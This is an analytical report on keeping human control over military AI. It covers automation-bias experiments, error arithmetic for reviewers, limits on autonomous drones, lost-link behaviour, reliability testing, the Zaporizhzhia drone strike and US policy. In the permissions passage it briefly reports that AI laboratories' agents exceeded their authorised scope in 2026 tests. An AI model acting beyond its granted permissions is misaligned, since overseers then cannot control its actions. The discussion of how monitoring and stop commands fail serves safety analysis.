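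The cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at almost the same rate (44.4 and 45.1 per cent). These rates probably exaggerate algorithm aversion, because the researchers counted people who did not switch after correct advice, and some of them may already have given the right answer. Random assignment would give 236 cadets about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

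Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic task in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. They asked trainee officers to protect a patrol with a remotely operated gun. Each trainee watched 12 clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a person carrying a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels of the kind vision software produces, some had wrong labels and some had none. The researchers tested 54 trainees with clear video and another 27 with dark, blurred video.

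The trainees made the right decision in 78 per cent of the clear clips and 69 per cent of the blurred ones. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. Many trainees misjudged one harmless object, an unusually shaped camera. The researchers estimated that a trainee watching the clear video had a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly about a person in military clothing with a rifle, but only a 32 per cent chance if that person held the camera. A correct label could have saved the person with the camera, but trainees apparently relied on their own judgement of the video. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake.

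The result does not rule out an effect of labels in combat. Only 27 people took part in the blurred round, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some trainees also felt no urgency, and people who have time to examine a scene need a label less.

The largest of these military studies took place in Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system. The paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

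This finding seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. It also contrasts with the testimony of the Israeli officers who described 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty reviews were probably wrong. The experiment and the testimony could both be accurate, because a soldier in an experiment has no commander demanding more targets and has not spent months watching the software get most cases right. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. A lower approval rate also does not show that participants caught more errors, since someone who distrusts software may reject good targets along with bad ones.

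The American and Australian experiments have another weakness as tests of automation bias. About half the advice participants received was wrong, whereas a fielded system might be wrong in 2 per cent of cases. Participants had many chances to notice that the advice was unreliable, and they worked for minutes rather than through a night shift. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how people supervise systems when errors are rare, which is when supervisors are likely to be least alert.

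The nine-country results come from civilians, and the West Point and Australian results come from students with military training but mostly no combat experience. It is reasonable to expect both automation bias and algorithm aversion among serving officers, because both appear in many kinds of work, but the percentages are unlikely to be the same. Surveys of more senior officers, such as *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), examine what makes them trust AI, but stated trust does not show how many errors an officer would catch.

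### Training and explanations

The West Point comparison offers some support for training, but a better test would randomly assign similar soldiers to different courses, then count the errors they catch and the correct outputs they reject. After the first experiment in the Air Force series, organisers reported that participants needed little training to use the tools correctly, according to AFCEA, a defence communications association. Recognising when a tool is wrong is harder, so courses that teach only how to operate the software are unlikely to be enough.

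CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that military units appoint officers to teach colleagues about AI and to record both its errors and its users' mistakes. The proposal is sensible but untested. A reviewer who knows, for example, that the software often confuses buses with missile launchers can look for that error, which should help her more than a general warning to be careful.

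Explanations have stronger experimental support, but mainly as a remedy for algorithm aversion. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the gap in approval between the software's targets and those from human officers. According to the abstract, explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations", but Shereshevsky's account does not report whether participants became better at telling good targets from bad ones. If explanations make people accept both good and bad recommendations more often, they may replace aversion with automation bias.

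Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs made people think critically about the output and verify it independently. An explanation such as "the building matches known military sites" only repeats the claim, whereas a link to the latest satellite picture would let an officer check it.

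### Confidence scores and independent judgment

A confidence score estimates how likely the software is to be right about a particular case. The aircraft experiments instead tested the effect of a description of how well trained the adviser was. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. For the young civilians, the figures were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. This suggests that trained people may use information about reliability. But the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other, so the cadets' trust in the description did not help them detect errors.

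Scores could be more useful for deciding which cases a person reviews. Suppose the system in the earlier example sends the reviewer only the tenth of its decisions with the lowest confidence scores, and these contain 80 per cent of its errors. She would see 160 errors and 840 correct outputs. If her catch and override rates stayed the same, she would remove 96 errors and add 42, leaving 146 instead of 570. But nobody would examine the 40 errors with higher confidence scores, and an enemy who learned how to produce such errors could exploit them.

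Another remedy is to make people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Both aircraft experiments did this with every participant, which may have kept automation bias low. They had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much it helped. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested the idea more directly in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who answered questions about healthy meals. Designs that made people think before accepting the AI's advice, including one that required them to answer first, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though people liked those designs less.

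The reason for the effect probably applies in warfare too, although healthy meals are a very different subject. Someone who has already written "school" has to notice that the software's answer is "barracks". The method could suit planned strikes and supply decisions, but it takes too long for an operator with 20 seconds per drone. It also helps little if the person and the software rely on the same outdated record, and it could strengthen algorithm aversion, because people may defend an answer once they have given it.

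### Test errors and extra reviewers

Airports give screeners practice with rare threats by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they examine. Supervisors could likewise plant false cases in a military reviewer's daily work, as well as in practice target lists. If she checks 200 outputs a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, she will see a real error once every five days on average. Two planted errors a day would give her regular practice. Supervisors would need to count the correct outputs she rejects as well as the errors she catches, or they might reward her for rejecting everything.

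None of the military experiments described here tested this method. It would probably help people most in catching errors that resemble the planted ones, and they could still miss a new kind of failure. A reliable safeguard must also stop anyone from acting on the planted cases, particularly in a live targeting system.

Adding staff gives each reviewer more time, but having a second person check the same cases can make the results better or worse. The table continues the example of 10,000 decisions and assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently.

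| Arrangement | Machine errors left | Errors added by reviewers | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| One reviewer checks everything | 80 | 490 | 570 |
| Two reviewers, either of whom can override | 32 | 956 | 988 |
| Two reviewers, who must both agree to override | 128 | 25 | 153 |
| One reviewer checks the least certain tenth | 104 | 42 | 146 |

Letting either reviewer override gives the most errors in total but leaves the fewest machine errors uncorrected. This is best for approving strikes if a missed error could kill civilians and a mistaken refusal only delays an attack. Requiring both to agree suits routine supply orders, where the two kinds of error do about equal harm. In practice, the two reviewers will often make the same mistakes, so the second reviewer will change the results less than the table shows.

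## Testing, operating limits and the ability to intervene

Even good reviewers miss some of a machine's errors, and a weapon that has lost its radio link has no reviewer. Before switching a system on, engineers and commanders can reduce the harm from such errors by restricting what it may do, giving people a way to stop it and testing how often it fails.

### Limits set before launch

A commander might want a drone to search a valley for rocket launchers and attack any that its software recognises. She can limit the area, the duration of the search, the type of target and the number of attacks. The Senate's draft defence bill would also set design requirements for such weapons.

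An area limit protects people outside the valley. A drone flying at 30 metres a second can travel 54 kilometres in half an hour, so without a boundary a navigation error could take it to another town. But the software enforces the boundary using its own estimate of the drone's position. If an enemy transmits false satellite signals that shift this estimate by two kilometres, the drone can cross the real boundary without triggering the limit. The commander can leave a two-kilometre margin around the nearest village, but only if she knows how large the error could be.

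A time limit keeps the attack soon after the last check of the valley. If the commander's staff saw no civilians there at noon, that is fair evidence that the valley is still clear at 12:10, but poor evidence by 15:00. Time limits are among the most dependable limits because an onboard clock needs no radio link. They fail when the scene changes faster than the commander expected, for example if a school bus enters the valley five minutes after launch.

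Limiting the target type prevents attacks on objects that look nothing like a launcher, such as houses. It doesn't protect a lorry loaded with long pipes, which the software may mistake for a launcher, or the patients in a clinic beside a real launcher. The commander could forbid attacks near people, but the drone would then have to detect them.

A cap on the number of attacks matters most for guns and swarms, which can repeat a mistake. If 50 drones share a fault that makes buses look like launchers, they could hit 50 buses before anyone learns about the first. Requiring the swarm to pause after three strikes until a person has checked the results would limit the loss to three buses. The drones can share a cap only while they can communicate, so each needs its own allowance in case jamming separates them. In air defence, a cap can backfire because an enemy could use it up with cheap decoys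 and then send the real missiles.

For a planning agent, the equivalent limits are permissions, such as which databases it can read and which orders it can send. Written instructions alone are not enough, since AI laboratories' own agents exceeded their authorised scope in tests in 2026. An agent without access to the order system is much less likely to send an order than one that has access but is told not to use it.

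### Monitoring and the stop command

Monitoring can reveal a drone drifting off course, or software that applies the label "launcher" to five times as many vehicles today as it did yesterday. As in air defence, monitoring fails if the operator's screen shows the software's label without the evidence for it.

If an operator notices that a drone is about to attack the wrong target, her stop command has to arrive before the attack becomes irreversible. Suppose the video takes one second to reach her, she needs five seconds to recognise that the target is a bus and press the button, and the command takes one second to reach the drone. At 30 metres a second, the drone covers 210 metres in that time, so she cannot prevent a mistake that becomes visible only in the last 210 metres. Designers could make the drone circle once before it attacks, which would give her more time but also give the enemy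 more time to shoot it down.

Jamming can prevent an operator's stop command from reaching a drone. Designers can address this by having the drone attack only while it receives a coded permission signal, so that jamming prevents the attack. But an enemy can then disarm the drone with a jammer, so it loses one of autonomy's main advantages. Better radios can make jamming harder, but a force still has to decide what the drone will do when jamming succeeds.

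### What a system does when it loses its link

Jammers can block a drone's control link, its satellite navigation or both. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes navigation software that recognises landmarks such as crossroads when satellite signals disappear. The software can fly the drone home or keep it flying until the signals return. A drone that loses its control link needs a similar default response, and each option has risks.

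| Default after losing the control link | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | A cargo or reconnaissance drone with a clear way back | The enemy follows it to the launch site, or it cannot find the way |
| Circle and wait | A short interruption | The battery runs out over a town |
| Land at once | A cargo drone over open ground | It blocks a road or delivers its load to the enemy |
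| Abandon the attack and self-destruct | An armed drone over empty land | Debris or the explosion injures people below |
| Continue the attack | A fixed target that a person has already chosen | Civilians arrive and nobody can call it off |

The best default response to a lost link may change during a flight, since self-destruction is reasonable over a lake but dangerous over a market. It also depends on what the vehicle is carrying. A ground robot can usually stop and wait, but if it is carrying a wounded soldier under fire, stopping may kill the soldier.

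Someone must also decide how long the signal must be absent before the link counts as lost. With a limit of two seconds, a drone might abandon its mission when a hill briefly blocks the signal. With a limit of 60 seconds, it could fly 1.8 kilometres before the default takes effect, with nobody able to intervene.

### Records

To reconstruct an attack, investigators need a record of the software version, the commander's settings, the drone's position, its camera images, the label and score for each object, and every command. This record can help prevent a mistake from being repeated. If a drone hits a bus, for example, investigators can use the record to establish whether the operator drew the boundary in the wrong place, which calls for better procedures, or the software mislabelled the bus, which calls for better software.

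When an attack drone explodes, the blast may destroy its recorder. The drone can transmit its last images before impact, but jamming may block them. The launch crew can at least keep a copy of the settings and software version on the ground, and a second drone can film the attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks harder to verify and easier to deny.

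Encryption stops an enemy from reading the memory of a captured drone, but it also stops outside investigators unless the drone's owner gives them the key.

### What a clean test record proves

If a weapon completes 300 test flights without a failure, its true failure rate could still be almost 1 per cent. When a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5 per cent likely:

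(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 trials the bound is 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. The true failure rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that. If the armed forces launched 1,000 of these weapons, a failure rate just under the bound would mean almost ten failures.

Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 20 flights a day, that is more than four years of testing, so the budget of the Pentagon's test office affects what anyone can claim about a weapon's reliability. If one trial fails, the testers need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. The weapon must also be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, it would complete 30,000 trials without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time.

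These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers fly 30 times in each of ten places, and the drone's success depends entirely on the place, the 300 flights amount to only ten independent trials. The upper bound on the share of places where the drone fails is then 26 per cent.

A large test may also contain few of the cases that matter most. If a bus appears in only six of the 300 flights and the drone ignores it each time, the result is compatible with a drone that attacks up to 39 per cent of buses. Testers would learn more by including a bus in half the flights, even though buses appear less often than that in war.

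Computer simulation can run 30,000 trials overnight. It is good for finding faults and choosing which real flights to make, but it cannot reveal a problem that its programmers left out. If they did not simulate dust on the camera lens, a drone that fails in dust could still pass every trial. Testers therefore need to make some real flights in the simulated conditions and check whether the results are similar.

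### Testing against an enemy

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that failures occur by chance, but an enemy will look for ways to cause them. A paint pattern that makes a bus look like a launcher might occur by chance once in a million scenes, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every bus and make the weapon fail every time.

In hostile testing, a team tries to defeat the system. Its members might jam the control link, transmit false positions, put heaters in empty lorries or hide launchers under farm sheeting. They should know how the system works, since an enemy may capture one. Their results do not give a failure rate, because they deliberately choose the hardest cases. But an enemy with months to spare will probably find any serious weakness that the team finds in an afternoon.

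Testing helps only if someone acts on the results, and the Army did too little about the faults that pre-war tests had found in Patriot.

### Updates and learning after deployment

A test result applies to one version of a system in a particular range of conditions. A drone that passed its tests in summer may fail in snow, or after the enemy changes its camouflage. It may also start attacking friendly vehicles if its own side buys lorries that look like the enemy's.

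Software updates create the same problem more often. Small Wars Journal notes that military institutions write rules for equipment when they buy it, but an update a week later can greatly expand what it does. If engineers release an update every week and testers fly 20 trials a day, they can complete only 140 trials of each version. Even if none of those trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2 per cent. Thousands of flights without a failure on earlier versions give some reassurance, but a small change to image-recognition software can cause errors in cases the software used to get right.

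Testers can save time by running each new version on a library of recorded cases, especially those that earlier versions got wrong. This catches old faults that have returned, but may miss new ones. Engineers can also put the geographic boundary, time limit and cap on attacks in a separate small program that updates to the recognition software cannot alter. Most of the evidence that those limits work then remains valid after an update, although the new version might still give the small program a wrong position.

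Some systems could change without an update. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, contrasts software that learns only from a fixed dataset with software that keeps learning after deployment. Testers can measure the first kind and identify its weaknesses before use. Certification of the second kind describes only how it behaved when tested, and that behaviour may later change. An enemy can also use camouflage or electronic warfare to distort the data this software learns from.

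A system that learns from its own results can reinforce its mistakes. For example, a drone fleet might learn from its strikes and count every burning vehicle as a correctly identified launcher. If it hits a bus, the software records a success and becomes slightly more likely to identify other buses as launchers.

Areej proposes limits on where and when adaptive weapons can operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to deactivate them if their behaviour changes. Monitoring and deactivation usually require a communications link, so they would be least effective under jamming. It is safer to collect data in the field, retrain the software at a base and test it before release. This is slower, and an enemy who changes camouflage every few days may keep ahead of the tests. But commanders would at least know which version they were using and what tests it had passed.

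### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The Russian drone that killed three people at a Zaporizhzhia petrol station on 6 July 2026 did not reach its probable target. It hit a wall and exploded while heading for the station, according to the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). The drone was a Molniya, a small, cheap type that resembles a model aeroplane.

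Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), explains why Ukrainian specialists think no person picked the final target. Each piece of evidence supports a different part of that conclusion.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | No pilot steered the drone by radio | Whether it followed a preset route to fixed coordinates |
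| Cameras and Nvidia minicomputers | The drones could analyse images on board | Whether they did so to navigate or to choose targets |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone could navigate by landmarks | How it chose the object to attack |
| Code for recognising objects such as propane tanks | The software could pick out a target by type | Whether it did so on this flight |

The code is the most important evidence. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish account in Rzeczpospolita, explains that the missing antenna alone would not prove that the drone chose a target, because it could have been flying a programmed route. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable would also emit no radio signals, though none of these accounts mentions a cable.

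Outsiders have confirmed only part of this evidence. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they contained its Jetson Orin computer. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The description of that drone's stored images and code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and no independent laboratory appears to have published an analysis.

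The hardware may also have varied between drones. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*, a Romanian report about a recovered Molniya, identifies the drone's computer as a FlyCore FC-202 board. This and the Nvidia finding could both be correct if the report concerns a different drone, or if one board controlled the flight and the other processed images. But the difference is a reason not to assume that every Molniya carried the same hardware.

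Other evidence makes onboard target choice more plausible. Ukraine told The New York Times that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones shot down Molniyas with AI components there in late June. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Ukrainian government adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that another Russian model, the V2U, attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May.

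According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian analysts had already inferred from the V2U's lack of control equipment, its onboard computer and its behaviour in battle that the drone was autonomous. Their reasoning was much the same as in the Molniya case, so both findings could contain the same mistake. But repeated observations of V2U drones choosing targets would be stronger evidence than missing control equipment alone.

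The evidence that nobody was piloting the drone on 6 July is therefore strong. There is also good evidence that its software could recognise propane tanks, though most of it comes from one side in the war. The evidence that the software had selected a tank on this flight is weaker, because the drone hit a wall first. The last camera images, with the software's labels and scores, could settle this if they survived.

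Even if the investigators are right, the drone may not have met the American definition of an autonomous weapon. Operators reportedly sent it to a particular station. If the station was the target, a person selected it and the software chose only where to strike. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it from the objects it found there.

More human control in the last seconds might not have saved anyone. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. If so, people had already chosen to attack a place that civilians used. A fuse that armed only after the camera had recognised a target might have prevented the explosion at the wall, but it would not have made a hit on the tanks any less dangerous.

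### The reported Ukrainian test

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers without human supervision. He told New Scientist that the drones had searched for and attacked targets in "Terminator mode", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Small Wars Journal reports that the test took place near the town of Chasiv Yar in around mid-2024.

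Kokhanovskyy is the only named source for the claim, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. As head of a drone company, he may know about such tests, but he has a commercial reason to advertise what drones can do. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed and quotes a Ukrainian commander who said his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems.

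The evidence for the deaths is indirect, because the quadcopters sent back no video. Piloted drones later flew over the area and found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". People concluded from this that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers. But artillery or another drone could have killed them, and they might have died before the test began. It is also unclear how many of the ten drones hit anything.

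If his account is accurate, the test used few of the possible limits. The drones were to attack anything they detected within a set area, which would have included a wounded Ukrainian soldier crawling back through it. The operators relied on the boundary, the number of drones and battery life to limit the attacks, and nobody could stop an attack once the link was gone. InternetUA points out that such a mission risks hitting friendly troops or civilians and needs careful planning.

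Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, and that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the rule. The evidence for more recent tests is firmer. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine was testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently, and Meduza notes that no deaths have been reported from them. His statement makes it more believable that Ukraine would have tried such drones in 2024, but it does not show that they killed anyone near Chasiv Yar. Pictures of the area taken just before and during the attack could have provided that evidence.

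## United States rules and the dispute over suppliers' limits

Under American policy, a unit could use a drone like the ones that reportedly hunted Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar only after senior Pentagon officials had approved it twice. Software that plans a campaign or orders spare parts does not need this approval. Private companies supply much of this software, and in 2026 one of them, Anthropic, went to court after the Pentagon penalised it for limiting what the military could do with its product.

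### Two reviews before a weapon enters service

Under the Department of Defense directive on autonomy, an autonomous weapon must pass two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding, and three officials must approve it at each. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises the officials.

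Formal development begins only after engineers have finished a preliminary design, so early experiments do not need the first approval. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, even if its makers still call it a prototype. A unit therefore needs the second approval to take an experimental drone to war, but not to try one out in an exercise.

| Subject | First review, before formal development | Second review, before fielding |
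|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, training and doctrine allow it |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | The developers have a plan for realistic tests, including enemy action | The tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
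| Correcting faults | No separate requirement | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

For a drone that searches a valley for rocket launchers, reviewers would first check that a commander can limit the area and duration of the search, and that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Before the second review, testers would have to fly the drone against decoys and jamming, and trained operators would have to show that they understood what it could and could not do.

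These criteria contain no numbers. The directive leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to be set under the authority of the under secretary for research, and it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. One group of reviewers could therefore approve a drone that hits the wrong vehicle once in 500 attacks, while another could reject it. The numbers should vary by weapon, because a jammer that fails does less harm than a bomb that does. But unless the number for each weapon is published, outsiders cannot tell how strict its review was.

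An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. An update that lets the valley drone attack boats would surely qualify. A weekly update to its image-recognition software might not, even though a series of small updates could change the drone's behaviour as much as a single large update.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the whole senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. This flexibility makes sense when troops are dying for lack of a defence, but almost any commander in a war could claim an urgent need.

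The policy lists no banned weapons, so passing the review is the main hurdle. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four kinds of weapon are exempt: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised defences of crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks; supervised defences of uncrewed vehicles; and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The supervised defences may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people.

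| Example | Senior review |
|---|---|
| A drone that attacks any rocket launcher it recognises in an area | Required |
| A missile that can hit only the launcher its operator selected | Exempt |
| A supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a crewed base | Exempt |
| The same gun, set to fire at people approaching the fence | Required |
| A supervised gun on a robot truck that shoots at drones attacking the truck | Exempt |
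| A jammer that selects enemy drones by itself | Exempt |
| An unarmed supply truck that drives itself | Outside the directive |
| A cyber weapon that selects its own targets | Outside the directive |

The exemptions for defence exist because an operator may have only seconds to stop a missile. But restricting a weapon to attacking equipment does not always protect people, because there may be people inside. In 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado flown by two men, which appeared on the crew's screens as a materiel target.

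The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Kallenborn, an analyst quoted by Breaking Defense, thought it made an armed robot dog easier to develop. The exemption covers only supervised defence against equipment, so a robot dog that searched a building for soldiers would still need the review. Because the same gun can be used against equipment or soldiers, the directive requires commanders to get approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption.

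Weapons exempt from the senior review still have to pass ordinary testing and legal review. The counter-drone memo that Hegseth signed in September speeds up some of those reviews, so a supervised drone defence can avoid the senior review and get a quicker legal one. That makes it more important for the remaining testers to check the defence against friendly air traffic.

### Rules for supply and planning software

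The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to maintenance forecasts, stock orders or a staff's planning tools. Whether it applies to targeting software is disputed. For systems outside the directive, the Pentagon relies mainly on general AI policy, which is broader but weaker.

That policy began in February 2020, when the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles calling for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2021 a Pentagon memo added six tenets for responsible AI, on matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

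The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined how ten AI projects had followed the tenets, and *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), from the public radio station KJZZ, describes the findings. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

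Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Staffing is stronger evidence of a problem. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in its Responsible AI Division in 2023, but only three were occupied in February 2026. If those three people had to advise all 300 projects, each would have about 100. GAO's director for the review, Alissa Czyz, also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding department instruction.

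A newer instruction is binding, but it concerns how programmers write software. Since 8 September 2026, developers have had to treat code written by AI as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-made change to a function that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models they used. These rules could catch a faulty line in a program that orders batteries, but they would not help a supply officer decide whether to trust the order.

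In June, the White House ordered a further policy for AI in national security systems, which should cover much planning software. Federal law generally doesn't count routine logistics applications as national security systems. So although a shortage of tyres can stop an attack, a program that orders them may come under the guidance for ordinary government AI.

### The June memorandum

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and ensure they can control it. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system, which is closer to human control as a commander would experience it. The memorandum does not itself require a person to approve each use of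 force. It replaces a Biden-era memorandum and its associated guidance.

The most contentious clause requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or enemy can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year if national security requires them.

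There is a good safety reason for the clause. A headquarters that has planned an evacuation with one program should not lose access to that program halfway through because the supplier has changed its mind. An unannounced update can also invalidate months of testing.

But the clause also limits a supplier's power to correct a dangerous fault. Suppose a company discovers on a Saturday night that its model sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarises orders, so that "do not shell the dam" becomes "shell the dam". Under the memorandum, the government decides whether to approve a repair, so if no official answers until Monday, staff may spend the weekend relying on a model that its maker knows to be faulty. A contract could solve this by naming a duty officer who can suspend the model at any hour.

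EPIC, an American privacy group, dismisses the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum does forbid unauthorised or unlawful surveillance and holds commanders accountable for compliance, but it gives citizens no right to enforce it in court.

The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September. In early December, the 2023 version still appeared to be the latest public text. An unpublished revision is possible, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex and the Pentagon did not disclose its April revision of targeting doctrine until NDTV carried Bloomberg's account of it.

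Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says the update could radically change the American approach. The memorandum itself gives less indication of such a change. It requires the new directive to respect the chain of command and fit the policies on suppliers and controllability, and orders an annual review. Yearly reviews could keep the rules up to date, but they could also make them easier to loosen, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress.

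### The 2027 defence bill

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve a draft defence authorisation act for 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The draft would put the Pentagon's review process into law, which would make it harder to change, and would keep the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association reports that the draft also includes language meant to clarify what the standard requires in practice.

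Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene or end its operation. Fail-safe mechanisms would have to allow manual control, and the people in charge would need adequate monitoring data. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. A central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The records and the repository would be the most useful additions. The directive calls for technology that people can audit, but a duty to keep target-selection records is more specific. A repository of near misses could let units learn from each other before anyone dies. If a gun in Poland nearly fires at a rescue helicopter, a crew in Kuwait with the same software should hear about it. Crews will report such cases only if they do not expect to be punished.

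Supervision and manual control are harder to apply to a weapon that has lost its radio link. If the law required a constant link, it would rule out drones that search for targets under jamming. If it required only a manual mode, such a drone could comply even though nobody could use that mode in flight. The committee probably did not intend a ban, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The final wording would need to make clear which requirement applies.

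The Senate text has support from both parties. It largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The House version instructs the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues, leaving the details to the department, as the Arms Control Association notes. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees a similar difference across the two bills, with the House version friendlier to industry and the Senate version sometimes more rigid.

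The House bill would create its own programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in development, testing, purchase and use, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Such a programme could record a faulty supply forecast as well as a mistaken attack, unlike the rules on autonomous weapons. The House committee's draft would also speed up the approval and deployment of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

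The bill then stalled in the Senate, which voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to military action against Iran and to the bill's total cost. The House passed its version on 22 July, by 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk and 216 to 212 according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

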